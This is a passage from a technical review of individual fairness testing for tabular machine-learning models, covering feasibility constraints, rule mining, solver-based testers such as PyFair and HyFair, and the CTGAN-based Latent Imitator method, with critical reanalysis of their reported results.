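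CausalFT has two safeguards against infeasible inputs. It keeps each value within the range seen in the training data, such as 17 to 90 for age in the Adult dataset, which gives the same protection as clipping. It also requires one record in every pair to come from the test data, which Du and Chen argue accounts for relations between features.

The second safeguard is weaker than it seems. If two records differ only in sex and one belongs to a real person, the other is that person's record with the sex flipped. A tester could produce every such pair without a search by flipping the sex in each test record, and the results would include women labeled "Husband".

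The published counts are also too high for this rule. The German Credit test set has 300 records, so with two sexes there can be at most 300 such pairs, but Du and Chen report an average of about 2,440 for the base generators on one neural network. They presumably applied the rule more loosely than they describe. If so, some pairs may contain no real person.

### Whether violations at unrealistic base instances matter

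Xiao and colleagues object to these test cases because the people they describe are unlikely to apply. Udeshi and colleagues partly agree. They write that their generated inputs are unlikely to follow the training data's distribution, so they advise against adding all of them to the training set.

However, they also claim that Aequitas produces no false positives, because every input it reports does get a different output when the sensitive attribute changes. Whether this is also evidence about real applicants depends on the type of model.

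A logistic regression without interaction terms scores each applicant with a weighted sum of the features. Changing the applicant's sex shifts the score by the same amount for everybody, so testing an impossible applicant measures the same weight that applies to real ones. Real applicants may still be too far from the threshold for the shift to change their decisions. A neural network or a random forest can use sex differently in different regions of the input space, so a violation found with impossible applicants may not occur with real ones. Gradient-based generators target neural networks, where results from impossible applicants are the weakest evidence about real ones.

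Lower estimates of discrimination after retraining do not necessarily show that these violations matter. Udeshi and colleagues added some of the generated inputs to the training data of six classifiers, and the estimated share of discriminatory inputs fell by 43% on average. But they estimated that share by sampling the whole input space uniformly, and their procedure keeps a retrained model only if the estimate has fallen. The result shows that the models became more consistent across all input combinations, but not whether real applicants benefited. Du and Chen also found less discrimination after retraining, but they measured it with CausalFT again, and accuracy fell by up to 5.8 percentage points on one of the networks.

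A better argument for testing beyond the dataset is that deployed models receive unusual inputs. Forms have missing entries, clerks make mistakes, and populations change. The Adult dataset describes Americans in 1994, so a model trained on it would now receive combinations of attributes that were rare or absent then. This justifies testing records of unusual people, such as a married man who lives with his parents, and counting any violations in full. The argument is much weaker for contradictory records, because a bank can reject or correct them before they reach the model.

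The tester can check a violation at a contradictory base instance by correcting the conflicting entry, for example by changing the male "Wife" back to "Husband", and comparing the corrected instance with a female "Wife". If the predictions still differ, the violation applies to people who could exist. Violations from ADF's local phase have a fair chance of remaining after the correction, because that phase mostly changes columns with little effect on the output. The global phase can also change influential columns, so correcting its changes is more likely to alter the result.

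## Enforcing valid ranges and feature relations with explicit constraints

Clipping checks one column at a time, so it allows a record whose sex is male and whose relationship is "Wife". Excluding that record requires a rule that covers both columns. Testers can write such rules by hand or mine them from a dataset, and must then decide how the generator should apply them.

Much of the relevant work comes from security research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker who alters a loan application and a tester who invents one must both produce a record of an applicant who could exist. But the attacker needs only one record that the model gets wrong, while the fairness tester needs two valid records.

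### Kinds of rule

Here, x is a record and x_i is its value in column i. The table lists the main kinds of rule, with an example of each.

| Kind of rule | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | l ≤ x_i ≤ u | a borrower's age is between 18 and 90 |
| Integer or category domain | x_i ∈ {v₁, …, v_m} | a loan runs for 36 or 60 months |
| Exactly one | z₁ + … + z_m = 1, each z_j is 0 or 1 | a person has exactly one relationship status |
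| Immutable feature | x′_i = x_i | the search may not change the native country |
| Linear relation | a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d ≤ b | open accounts do not exceed total accounts |
| Implication | if A(x), then B(x) | a person under 20 is not married |

Exactly-one rules are needed because neural networks often receive a category as several columns of zeros and ones, with one column per value. Without such a rule, a small step by the search can produce a record that is half "Husband" and half "Wife". Immutability rules compare an altered record with the original, whereas the other rules apply to a single record.

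*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes structure constraints, which apply to single features, from relation constraints, which link features. A tester can usually find structure constraints in the dataset's documentation. Relation constraints are harder to obtain, but only they exclude contradictory records.

The examples about loan terms and accounts come from a credit-scoring dataset used in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). The paper's rule language joins comparisons with "and" and "or". It has no symbol for "implies", but "if A, then B" can be written as "not A, or B". The marriage rule becomes "age is at least 20, or marital status is not married".

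### Four ways to apply the rules

A generator might produce a married 15-year-old who wants a 45-month loan and has seven open accounts out of a total of five. This record would break the rules on age, loan term, accounts and marriage.

The simplest way to handle an invalid record is to reject it and generate another. Rejection works with any rule that a program can check, and every accepted record satisfies the rules. It needs few extra draws when violations are uncommon. If 24% of uniform draws are contradictory, as in the three Adult columns for sex, relationship and marital status, a valid record takes about 1.3 draws. But if a record had to pass 20 independent rules that each excluded 20% of draws, only 1.2% would pass, and a valid record would take about 87 draws. Random draws of continuous values will almost never satisfy an exact equation, such as one that fixes the monthly payment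 from the loan amount and term.

Repair, also called projection, replaces an invalid record with a nearby valid one. The table compares a repair that treats each column separately with one that applies all the rules together.

| | Age | Marital status | Loan term | Open accounts | Total accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated record | 15 | married | 45 | 7 | 5 |
| Columns repaired separately | 18 | married | 36 | 7 | 5 |
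| Columns repaired together | 20 | married | 36 | 5 | 5 |

The separate repair raises the age to the minimum and moves the loan term to the nearer allowed value, but leaves a married 18-year-old with more open accounts than total accounts. The joint repair raises the age to 20, which satisfies both the age limit and the marriage rule. Another joint repair could raise total accounts to seven. Either way, the repaired record describes a different applicant, so the tester has to run the model on it again.

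*CaFA* repairs features jointly using Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas. It ranks the features by how few rules involve them, lets Z3 change the least constrained ones and holds the rest fixed. It then uses binary search to look for the smallest number of features that Z3 needs to change.

A tester can also restrict how the search changes a record. *CaFA* scales each step to the feature's range, rounds integers, and replaces one category with another in a single step. It limits the change in a numerical feature to one thirtieth of its range, which is about two and a half years for ages from 17 to 90. It also tries to alter as few features as possible, since a real record already obeys the rules and each extra change could break one.

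These restrictions helped considerably in an experiment on detecting phishing websites. *CaFA* reports that 77.7% of its altered records obeyed a set of mined rules before repair, compared with 3.3% for PGD, a standard gradient attack. After repair, all the records from both methods obeyed the rules, but 87.6% of *CaFA*'s and 67.1% of PGD's still fooled the model. Repair should cause a similar loss in fairness testing, because some discriminatory instances will stop being discriminatory.

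A looser way to guide the search is to charge a penalty for each violation. Simonetto and colleagues translate rules into distances. For the loan term and accounts in the example, the penalty is

min(|45 − 36|, |45 − 60|) + max(0, 7 − 5) = 9 + 2 = 11.

The search subtracts this number from its score, so it moves toward valid records but may never reach one. The sum also combines different units, such as months and numbers of accounts, so a tester should put the features on a common scale first. CPGD, an earlier attack based on such penalties, did not lower the accuracy of any of five networks on the credit-scoring data. The improved version, CAPGD, reduced accuracy from between 66% and 70% to between 0.2% and 55.5%. It adapts its step size, uses momentum, and tries a random starting point as well as the original record. After each step, it also repairs equations by setting the feature on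 the left to the value of the expression on the right. This repair can break other relations, so the records still need a final check.

CAPGD found no valid successes on a network traffic dataset with 360 linear rules. A fairness test that finds no valid violations may likewise have failed to find valid records, so testers should report how many valid pairs the search tried.

The remaining option is to give a solver both the rules and a mathematical description of the model. The solver then searches for a valid input with the desired property, and can sometimes prove that none exists.

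### Rules in existing fairness testers

Some fairness testers use only a few hand-written rules. DICE, the tool that measures how many bits of protected information a model uses, keeps ages within a valid range. Monjezi and colleagues suggest adding a rule that nobody below a certain age is married to reduce false positives, but let the user choose the age.

In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use the rule that a married woman cannot be a "Husband". Their tool, HyFair, looks for people whose scores take many different values as their sensitive attributes vary. On one network trained on Adult, it found 2,245 discriminatory instances, but only about four reached the maximum of 19 distinct outcomes. Impossible counterparts could account for some of these extreme cases, and they acknowledge that some of their counterparts may still be unrealistic.

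Combinatorial testing, a general software testing method, relies more on rules. The tester writes an input model that lists the features, a few values for each, and the combinations to exclude. A program then builds a small set of records that includes every allowed pair of values, or every allowed triple for a stricter test.

In Adult, 64 of the 84 combinations of sex, relationship and marital status are free of contradictions, and 36 records are enough to cover every allowed pair of values. The program has to apply the exclusions while it builds the set, because deleting contradictory records afterwards might also remove some allowed pairs. The method covers combinations evenly, so the records can all be feasible and still not resemble the population.

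*Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2022) describes AITEST, a framework that infers most of its rules from the training data. For each categorical column, it records how often each value occurs. For each numerical column, it records the range and tries to fit one of five standard distributions. It then measures associations between columns and generates the columns in order, so that each can depend on those before it. For example, it aims to avoid generating married people under 20 when the training data contain none.

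Users can add, change or delete any of these rules, and their changes take precedence. For example, they can widen the range of women's salaries, delete the association between sex and salary, or set equal numbers of men and women even if the data have three men for every woman. This lets them decide whether a pattern is one that valid records must follow or a disparity that the test should not reproduce.

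Saha and colleagues' tool, AITEST, does not infer relations between two numerical columns, so it would miss the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. It also learns how a numerical column depends on only one category column at a time, because combinations of categories leave too few records to fit a distribution. It could therefore learn typical salaries for women and for people with master's degrees, but not for women with master's degrees. Its individual fairness test still creates each counterpart by flipping the protected attribute without adjusting the other features.

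### PyFair: putting the pair into the solver

Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, apply the rules to both members of the pair. Their tool, PyFair, joins two copies of the network under test. Both copies receive the same non-sensitive features n, but one receives the sensitive attributes p and the other p′. The combined network outputs 1 if the two copies give different labels and 0 otherwise.

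If D is the set of valid records, PyFair searches the set of valid pairs:

D₂ = {(p, n, p′) : (p, n) ∈ D, (p′, n) ∈ D and p ≠ p′}.

The search uses concolic testing, which runs the program on an actual input while recording the conditions the input meets. A solver then looks for an input that meets a different set of conditions, and the process repeats. If PyFair explores every path without getting an output of 1, it has proved that no discriminatory pair exists in D₂, provided the formulas describe the network and the rules exactly.

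The solver's results depend on what the tester includes in D, the input domain. Huang and colleagues list bounds, integer and category domains, and exactly-one rules, and they define D as every combination of the allowed values. This definition allows a record that lists a woman as a "Husband", so the solver can return one. They warn that a solver may produce records outside the intended domain if the tester leaves out a constraint.

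If the rules leave D too broad, the solver may find a discriminatory pair that includes an impossible person, but a proof that no discriminatory pair exists still covers every realistic pair in D. Rules that make D too narrow weaken the proof instead, because it does not cover the people they exclude, though any pair the solver finds still obeys the rules. A tester who wants a proof should therefore use only rules that are certain, while one who wants convincing examples can use stricter ones.

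### Rules that block the flip

Adding the missing rule that "Husband" implies "male" to D leaves husbands without valid counterparts, because PyFair holds relationship fixed while it changes sex. The same applies to wives if "Wife" implies "female". With both rules, D₂ excludes husbands and wives, who make up about 45% of the people in the Adult training file. PyFair could then correctly prove that D₂ contains no discriminatory pair even if the model treated married men and married women differently.

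Rejecting infeasible pairs has the same effect. Changing the sex in the 36 records for combinatorial testing would make eight of them infeasible, and a filter would remove those eight pairs. The test would lose every "Husband" and "Wife" record, so its estimate would cover only the other records.

Repair keeps these people in the test, but the tester has to make the new sex immutable during the repair. Otherwise, the repair could change a female "Husband" back to male, which satisfies the rules with a single edit but undoes the flip. With the sex fixed, "Husband" can be changed to "Wife" or to "Own-child", because a married woman may live with her parents. Both repairs change one entry, so the rules alone do not determine which counterpart is right.

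When a test changes a spouse's sex, the tester can keep the relationship value consistent with a rule that swaps "Husband" and "Wife", but no comparable rule gives the right occupation or weekly hours.

Sometimes a constraint should block a change to the sensitive attribute. If that attribute is age, a constraint that children cannot be married stops the tester from changing a married 40-year-old's age to ten. The tester can still compare the 40-year-old with a married 60-year-old.

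### Mining rules from data

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, and a dataset with dozens of features can have too many relations to list. Frequent-pattern mining is an automatic alternative that treats each record as a set of items, such as "male", "Husband" and "married", and finds items that often occur together. The support of a set is the share of records that contain it. The confidence of a rule "if A, then B" is the share of records with A that also have B.

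FP-Growth is a standard algorithm for finding these sets efficiently. Numerical features such as age first have to be divided into ranges. The algorithm then counts every item and drops those below a minimum support. It reads the data again, sorts the remaining items in each record from most to least common, and adds the record to a tree as a path. Records that begin with the same items share the start of their path, and each point on the tree stores the number of records that pass through it. To find the frequent sets that include "Husband", the algorithm collects the paths that lead to that item, builds a smaller tree from them and repeats the process. This avoids listing and counting every possible combination. A separate step turns the frequent sets into rules with high enough confidence.

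The minimum support excludes rules about small groups first, which is a serious weakness in a fairness test. In Adult's training file, about 40% of people are husbands but just under 5% are wives, because the file contains far more men than women. With a minimum support of 5%, FP-Growth could find "if Husband, then male" but not "if Wife, then female". A filter based on those rules would reject a female "Husband" but accept a male "Wife".

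*CaFA* mines denial constraints, which come from database research. A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. For example, the Adult dataset gives education both as a level and as a number, so no two people can have the same level and different numbers. To check a generated record, *CaFA* compares it with a real one. If the real person has a bachelor's degree and the number 13, a generated person with a bachelor's degree must also have the number 13.

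The miner, FastADC, finds soft constraints, which may have a few exceptions. *CaFA* allows a violation rate of up to 1% for each constraint, so that one malformed record does not eliminate a useful one. Pairing 5,000 constraints with every training record in Adult would require about 141 million checks, so *CaFA* ranks the constraints, favouring those that are short, well supported and rarely violated, and compares each with only one real record.

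### How good mined rules are

A useful set of rules accepts real records, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call completeness, and rejects invalid ones, which they call soundness. They measured completeness as the share of real test records that obey every mined rule. To measure soundness, they took records that passed, altered each one to break a rule known to hold for the dataset, and counted how many the mined rules rejected. The table gives their results on Bank Marketing. Valiant's algorithm is an older method that accepts only rules without exceptions.

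| Mined rules | Number of rules | Real records accepted | Broken records caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

No constraint set did well at both accepting real records and rejecting broken ones. The medium set balanced the two best, but it rejected about one in nine real records and accepted a quarter of the broken ones. On Adult, 5,000 constraints accepted 84.7% of real records. A fairness test needs two valid records, so if the two checks were independent, about 72% of realistic pairs would pass.

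The soundness figures are also less certain than they look because they rest on only four known rules, two of which cover the same link between whether the bank had contacted a client before and how that earlier campaign ended. Another rule requires students to be single and no older than 35. Although 99.8% of the records satisfy it, a 40-year-old student would not, so a set of learned rules can score higher by rejecting people who could exist.

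The choice of rules can change the main result of a test. When *CaFA* used a weak set of rules on Bank Marketing, about 78% of its attacks produced a record that obeyed the rules and that the model misclassified, compared with about 30% under a much better set. A count of "feasible" discriminatory instances could be just as sensitive to the rules, so it means little unless the tester also reports how many real records the rules accept and how many invalid ones they reject.

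Even a good set of constraints can miss important rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to edit 11 real phishing websites to match altered records of their features. Adding the mined constraints made this possible no more often than keeping the number of changed features small. The constraints included coarse relations, such as a web address having no more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of link. In a loan dataset, mining might likewise find the link between "Husband" and "male" but miss a limit on debt that depends on both income and loan term.

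Small datasets cause the opposite problem, because a miner can find false rules in them. Suppose 80% of applicants own a phone, and ten applicants share some combination of job and housing. Even if phone ownership is unrelated to that combination, all ten will own a phone about 11% of the time. A miner that checks 10,000 such groups would find over 1,000 coincidental rules with no exceptions. In a dataset as small as German Credit, many combinations are this rare. If a rule holds for all ten people in a group, its true exception rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 people with no exceptions.

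Testers can reduce these errors by mining rules on one part of the data and checking them on another. They should also review the rules that involve a sensitive attribute, since there are usually few enough to read by hand. A mined rule that women do not work in a certain trade may be accurate for the dataset and still exclude the applicants the test should protect.

### What solvers cost

Solvers give the strongest guarantees but can take hours. With age and sex as sensitive attributes, PyFair took 11 seconds to find a discriminatory pair in one German Credit network and more than 11 hours in another. It found pairs in 15 of 17 networks. Of the remaining two searches, one timed out and one ended without a proof, so those networks could still be unfair.

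Proving fairness is harder than finding a violation. Huang and colleagues made five networks fair with respect to age by setting all the weights from that input to zero, so a developer could see that they were fair by looking at the weights. With a limit of 30 minutes per network, PyFair verified only two, one in 40 seconds and the other in 29 minutes 58 seconds.

The type of solver makes a large difference. HyFair describes the network with linear equations and whole-number variables, while an earlier tool, Fairify, uses logical formulas and Z3. Akash and colleagues found more discriminatory instances with HyFair on 17 of 20 networks. On one Adult network, HyFair took half a second on average to find its first instance, while Fairify took 82 seconds. They also noticed that Z3's examples tended to be close together, while HyFair's came from different regions, often near the boundary between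 fair and unfair behaviour. Neither solver is guided towards typical people, because every record that obeys the rules is an equally good answer.

Akash and colleagues report that HyFair certified two Bank Marketing networks as fair, yet in their own comparison Fairify found discriminatory instances in both, with an average of 8.4 in one. The two results cannot both be right if the tools checked the same question over the same set of valid records. The tools may have used different rules or tolerances, or one may have made an error. A tester who relies on a certificate should check the encoded rules and test any known discriminatory pair against them.

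## Sampling realistic inputs from a generative model: the Latent Imitator method

Explicit rules exclude impossible people but do not steer a search toward typical ones. A generative model can, because it learns from a dataset which values are common and which occur together, then produces new records with roughly the same patterns. Nobody has to write a rule linking "Husband" to "male", since almost every husband in the training data is a man.

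Latent Imitator (LIMI), which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a generative model to supply base instances. It then looks for the ones most likely to be discriminatory, which are those near the boundary between approval and refusal.

### How CTGAN produces records

LIMI generates records with CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables, whose two parts, a generator and a critic, train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into a record. The critic learns to tell real records from generated ones, while the generator learns to make that harder. The space of all possible codes is called the latent space. Small changes to a code usually produce small changes in the record, so a program can move gradually from one kind of applicant to another.

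Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues designed CTGAN (*Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN*, 2019) to handle two difficulties with tabular data. The first is that many numerical columns have several peaks. They found this in 57 of the 123 columns they examined. Weekly working hours, for instance, might peak at 20 and 40. CTGAN fits a set of bell curves to each numerical column and describes each value by its peak and its distance from that peak, divided by four times the peak's standard deviation. If the peak at 40 hours has a standard deviation of 2, then 44 hours becomes "second peak, 0.5".

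The other difficulty is rare categories. In 636 of 1,048 categorical columns, one value filled more than 90% of the rows, so a generator could omit the other values and its output would still look realistic. During training, CTGAN therefore picks a column at random, picks one of its values with a probability proportional to the logarithm of its frequency, and trains the generator to produce a record with that value. Husbands outnumber wives by about eight to one in the Adult dataset, but using logarithms reduces this ratio to about 1.3 to one. The generator is therefore often trained to produce records of wives, a group that rule mining with a 5% minimum support would miss.

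CTGAN beat one standard statistical method on seven of eight real datasets and another on all eight. Later networks of this type generally prepare columns as CTGAN does, according to *Tabular GANs for uneven distribution* (2020).

Even a well-trained CTGAN can produce a record of a female "Husband", because it gives the combination a low probability but doesn't rule it out. A tester who needs every base instance to be feasible still has to check the generated records against explicit rules.

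### LIMI step by step

LIMI needs the tested model's predictions and confidence scores but not its internal workings. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw one million random codes and have CTGAN turn them into records.
2. Run the model under test on every record and label each code with the prediction, such as "approve" or "refuse".
3. Discard the codes whose predictions have a confidence below 0.7.
4. Draw 50,000 codes from each class, repeating some if a class has too few.
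5. Fit a flat boundary, w·z + b = 0, that separates the two classes of code.
6. Move each of the original million codes, z, onto this boundary in one step.
7. Add two more codes, at a distance λ on either side.
8. Turn the three codes into records, change the sensitive attribute in each, and keep the first record whose prediction changes.

The boundary comes from a linear support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes. The vector w points straight across the boundary, and b sets the boundary's position. If |w| is the length of w, the distance from a code to the boundary and the three new codes are

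d = (w·z + b) / |w|

z₀ = z − d·w/|w|

z₊ = z₀ + λ·w/|w| and z₋ = z₀ − λ·w/|w|.

Suppose each code had only two numbers, with w = (3, 4), b = −5, λ = 0.3 and a starting code z = (3, 4). The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | (3 × 3 + 4 × 4 − 5) / 5 | 4 |
| Code on the boundary, z₀ | (3, 4) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Probe on the near side, z₊ | (0.6, 0.8) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.78, 1.04) |
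| Probe on the far side, z₋ | (0.6, 0.8) − 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.42, 0.56) |

If the positive side means approval, the starting code describes an applicant the model clearly approves, and the three new codes describe borderline applicants. LIMI adds the two probes because the model's real boundary is usually curved, so z₀ may lie slightly to one side of it.

LIMI computes one direction for the whole latent space and then needs only a little arithmetic for each latent code, whereas a gradient-based generator such as ADF computes a new direction at every step.

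Moving a code onto the boundary can also affect how realistic its record is. CTGAN draws its codes from a normal distribution, so codes near the centre are common and distant ones are rare. All moved codes end up at the same position along w. In the example that position is 1, which is well within the usual range. If the boundary lay 4 units from the centre, every moved code would be in a region where only about one random code in 30,000 falls, and CTGAN would have had little training in producing records there.

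### Counts and speed

Xiao and colleagues tested LIMI on Adult, Bank Marketing, a 600-record version of German Credit, and MEPS, a US survey of medical spending used to predict who will need care. Pairing these datasets with different sensitive attributes gave seven tasks. They compared LIMI with six other generators, three of which work only on neural networks. They limited each search to one hour and one million test cases, and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows the averages over the seven tasks.

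| Generator | Instances found, neural networks | Per second | Instances found, random forests | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMI | 149,711 | 50 | 10,780 | 3.0 |
| ExpGA | 49,981 | 24 | 4,323 | 1.2 |
| NeuronFair | 8,301 | 2.3 | n/a | n/a |
| EIDIG | 8,222 | 2.3 | n/a | n/a |
| SG | 8,121 | 2.3 | 4,881 | 1.4 |
| ADF | 7,987 | 2.2 | n/a | n/a |
| Aequitas | 2,451 | 0.7 | 317 | 0.1 |

LIMI found three times as many discriminatory instances as ExpGA on neural networks, and its records scored higher for naturalness than those of all six other methods. Its lead was smaller on random forests, where it found about 2.2 times as many instances as SG and 2.5 times as many as ExpGA. All seven of its random-forest searches ran for the full hour, probably because a forest of 100 trees takes longer to classify each record, and a search that needs little computation can't make up for that.

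Some individual results were close, which the averages don't show. On German Credit with sex as the sensitive attribute, LIMI found 164,569 instances in the neural network and ExpGA found 158,687. On the MEPS random forest, LIMI found only slightly more than SG, 3,958 to 3,865.

Training CTGAN took another 13 minutes on average. The speeds probably exclude this time, since they cover only the generation procedure. For sex on Adult, LIMI ran for about 34 minutes at 42 instances per second. Including the 13 minutes would lower that speed to 30, below ExpGA's 39. But a tester can train CTGAN once per dataset and reuse it for every model and sensitive attribute.

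LIMI's large counts of discriminatory instances do not show that it is especially good at picking them out. Its neural-network searches for sex discrimination on German Credit and MEPS finished early, so they presumably used up their million test cases. They found about 165,000 and 110,000 instances, or 16% and 11% of those cases. Flipping sex in the real records of those datasets changed the prediction for almost the same shares, 15.5% and 11.7%. If the counts leave out duplicates, LIMI's success rate was higher than these figures. Otherwise, its main contribution on these two tasks was a large supply of new records to test.

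### How much the boundary helps

Two experiments varied the boundary search. In the first, Xiao and colleagues tried different values of λ on the neural networks. Without the extra probes (λ = 0), LIMI found about 73,000 instances per task. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, it found 122,000 to 150,000. The average was highest at λ = 0.3, the value they used in the main experiments.

That peak may not mean much, because it comes entirely from the four tasks whose main searches ran for the full hour, where the count depends on the computer's speed. In the other three tasks, the best value was 0.1 or 0.2. The extra probes also give each code up to three chances to produce a discriminatory record instead of one, which could explain much of the improvement even if the probes come no closer to the real boundary.

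In the second experiment, they replaced the fitted boundary with a random one. The average count on Adult fell from 56,637 to 8,418, which is good evidence that the fitted boundary helps. The size of the effect is harder to interpret without knowing how far the random boundary was from the centre of the latent space, since a distant boundary would have produced poor records anyway.

They also used AUC to measure how well the flat boundary reproduced the model's decisions. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen approved code lies further toward the approval side than a randomly chosen refused one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%.

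| Dataset | Neural network, confident codes | Neural network, all codes | Random forest, all codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 96.7% | 86.4% | 89.7% |
| Bank Marketing | 95.5% | 85.6% | 94.6% |
| MEPS | 93.5% | 84.1% | 97.2% |
| German Credit | 82.2% | 67.8% | 76.5% |

The fit is worse for all codes than for confident ones because step 3 removes the cases the model classified with low confidence. Those cases lie near the real boundary, where LIMI's accuracy matters most.

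German Credit has by far the weakest fit, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the network overfitting its 600 training records. Yet LIMI found more discriminatory instances on this dataset than on any other, including 261,504 for age. Simply flipping age changed the network's prediction for 42% of the real records, so discriminatory instances were easy to find almost anywhere. A high count therefore doesn't show that LIMI has imitated the model's boundary well.

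### Whether boundaries run through typical records

Xiao and colleagues argue that a trained model's decision boundary lies close to most natural data, so records near the boundary should be more natural. They cite two studies of neural networks in support.

In one, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects. They estimated each picture's distance to the decision boundary, meaning the smallest change that would alter the prediction. After the first round of training, this distance tended to shrink, even late in training when the network already made few errors. Misclassified pictures were closest to the boundary. The shrinkage was much weaker in networks trained on adversarial examples.

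They say the result challenges the common belief that training pushes the boundary away from the data. That belief has a long history in machine learning. Support vector machines, for example, use the boundary with the widest gap on either side, on the assumption that a good boundary runs through regions with few examples.

The two views are compatible, because a natural record can be close to the boundary even if the nearest points on the boundary are unnatural. Mickisch and colleagues note that the boundary is close to a picture in only a few directions, which is why random noise rarely changes the prediction. The nearest point on the boundary may be the picture with a carefully calculated pattern of noise that no camera would produce.

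The other study, *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), describes a method for generating borderline inputs and calls finding them non-trivial. Generating such inputs shows that they exist, but not that natural data tend to lie near the decision boundary.

The argument also has a logical gap. Even if most real people are close to the boundary, most points near the boundary need not describe real people, because the boundary extends through the whole input space. In the made-up scoring model from the cleaner's case, an impossible person, a female "Husband" with 2 points for her job, is exactly on the boundary.

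ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair also move records toward the boundary, but their records scored lower for naturalness than LIMI's. Xiao and colleagues say this is because those generators change the raw values without restriction, while CTGAN limits what LIMI can produce. If they are right, LIMI's realism comes mainly from CTGAN rather than from moving records toward the boundary.

Tabular data offers a better reason to expect real people near the boundary. In the Adult dataset, two people with identical census records can have different incomes, so no boundary can separate high and low earners cleanly, and any reasonable boundary has to pass through a region that contains real people. This argument is weaker when the classes overlap less, so a tester should check the overlap in each dataset.

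Searching near the decision boundary is a good way to find discriminatory instances, whether or not they are natural. If flipping an applicant's sex moves the predicted probability by 0.05, the decision can change only for applicants within 0.05 of the threshold. But LIMI's instances therefore mostly describe borderline applicants, which makes them a poor sample for estimating how often all the bank's applicants would face discrimination. The search may also miss people further from the boundary for whom the flip has a much larger effect.

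Some software testers would object to staying near typical data. Dobslaw and Feldt (2024) compare it to testing a program only on inputs close to those already known, and want methods that also explore the boundary in less familiar regions. In a fairness test, such regions matter only if a real applicant could fall within them.

### Retraining on the generated instances

If realistic instances are better evidence about real people, they should also be better for repairing a model. Xiao and colleagues retrained each neural network on its original data plus a random sample of generated instances, 30% as large as the dataset. They then measured the share of discriminatory records among random inputs and among the records of the original dataset. The second measure is more useful because the original records describe real people.

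| Source of the added instances | Reduction among random inputs | Reduction among real records |
|---|---|---|
| LIMI | 45.67% | 32.81% |
| NeuronFair | about 15% | about 15% |
| ExpGA | about 6% | about 9% |

These are relative reductions, averaged over the tasks. For race on Adult, for instance, the share of discriminatory real records fell from 16.3% to 8.6%. The effect was smaller on MEPS, where the share for sex fell from 11.7% to 9.7%.

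This is the strongest evidence that LIMI's instances are useful for real people, but it doesn't show that realism is the cause, because the instances also lie near the decision boundary, where a small adjustment to the network can change many decisions. A cleaner experiment would compare LIMI's instances with ordinary CTGAN records that also failed the plain flip.

Accuracy fell by less than 1% on average, although the loss was between 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points for race and age on Adult and for age on Bank Marketing. *Experiments And Reproduce*, the online supplement to LIMI, states that the tested models were trained on the full datasets. Accuracy was therefore probably measured on training data, which would explain the perfect score on German Credit before retraining. How much accuracy the retrained models would lose on new applicants is unknown.

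Group fairness improved much less. The gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions shrank by 9.86%, and the average gap in their true and false positive rates shrank by 28.38%. Because the gaps were small to begin with, these improvements averaged only 0.02 and 0.03 in absolute terms. On Bank Marketing, the first gap fell from 0.23 to 0.21 and the second stayed at 0.07. LIMI still did better there than ExpGA, whose instances widened the first gap to 0.28.

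The weak effect on group fairness is unsurprising, because training on pairs that differ only in sex does not stop a model from using related features such as salary or occupation.

### The plain flip at the end

LIMI still creates each counterpart by changing only the sensitive attribute. Xiao and colleagues defend this by reporting that the sensitive attributes are not significantly correlated with any other attribute. They give average Spearman correlations among attributes of 0.09 for Adult, 0.10 for German Credit, 0.06 for Bank Marketing and 0.05 for MEPS.

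Averages like these hide the strong link between sex and relationship in Adult. Spearman's coefficient is also a poor measure for categories, because it depends on the order in which they are numbered. Numbering "Wife", "Own-child" and "Husband" differently would change the coefficient even though the data would describe the same people.

More realistic base instances can make the problem worse. Husbands and wives make up 45% of the records in Adult's training file. If a generator reproduces that share and pairs each value with the right sex, flipping sex produces a contradictory counterpart in 45% of cases. With uniform random drawing, only a third of records contain "Husband" or "Wife", and half of those are contradictory before the flip and consistent after it, so only about 17% of counterparts are contradictory.

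Some of LIMI's instances for sex on Adult may therefore be false alarms, and retraining on them trains the model on records of women listed as husbands as well as on plausible records of women. The test remains useful for attributes with few links to other columns, such as race on Adult.

Xiao and colleagues used LIMI's global search to supply seeds for the local searches of other test generators, and found about 1.65 times as many discriminatory instances as those generators found alone. But the local searches alter raw values one at a time, so CTGAN no longer helps keep the extra records realistic.

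### Later generators

Boundary-guided testing, proposed by Yin, Zhao and Song in 2024, also looks for natural instances near a model's decision boundary. It too ends by simply flipping the protected attribute, as *TabChange* points out. *Latent Search-Based Boundary Aware Fairness Testing for Deployed Deep Models* (Sun, Zhao and Song, 2025) also searches the latent space and takes the decision boundary into account.

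Zhao and Song also worked on *Cobweb* (Guo, Zhao and Song, 2025), a generator with nearly the opposite aim. It spreads its first records evenly across the input space, then rewards a search for moving outward into regions with few records. *Cobweb* reports being about 1.6 times as effective as earlier generators, with greater diversity, and that retraining reduced individual fairness violations by 57% on average. This reduction is larger than LIMI's, but the two figures come from different experiments. If the 57% refers to random inputs, it is weak evidence about real applicants.

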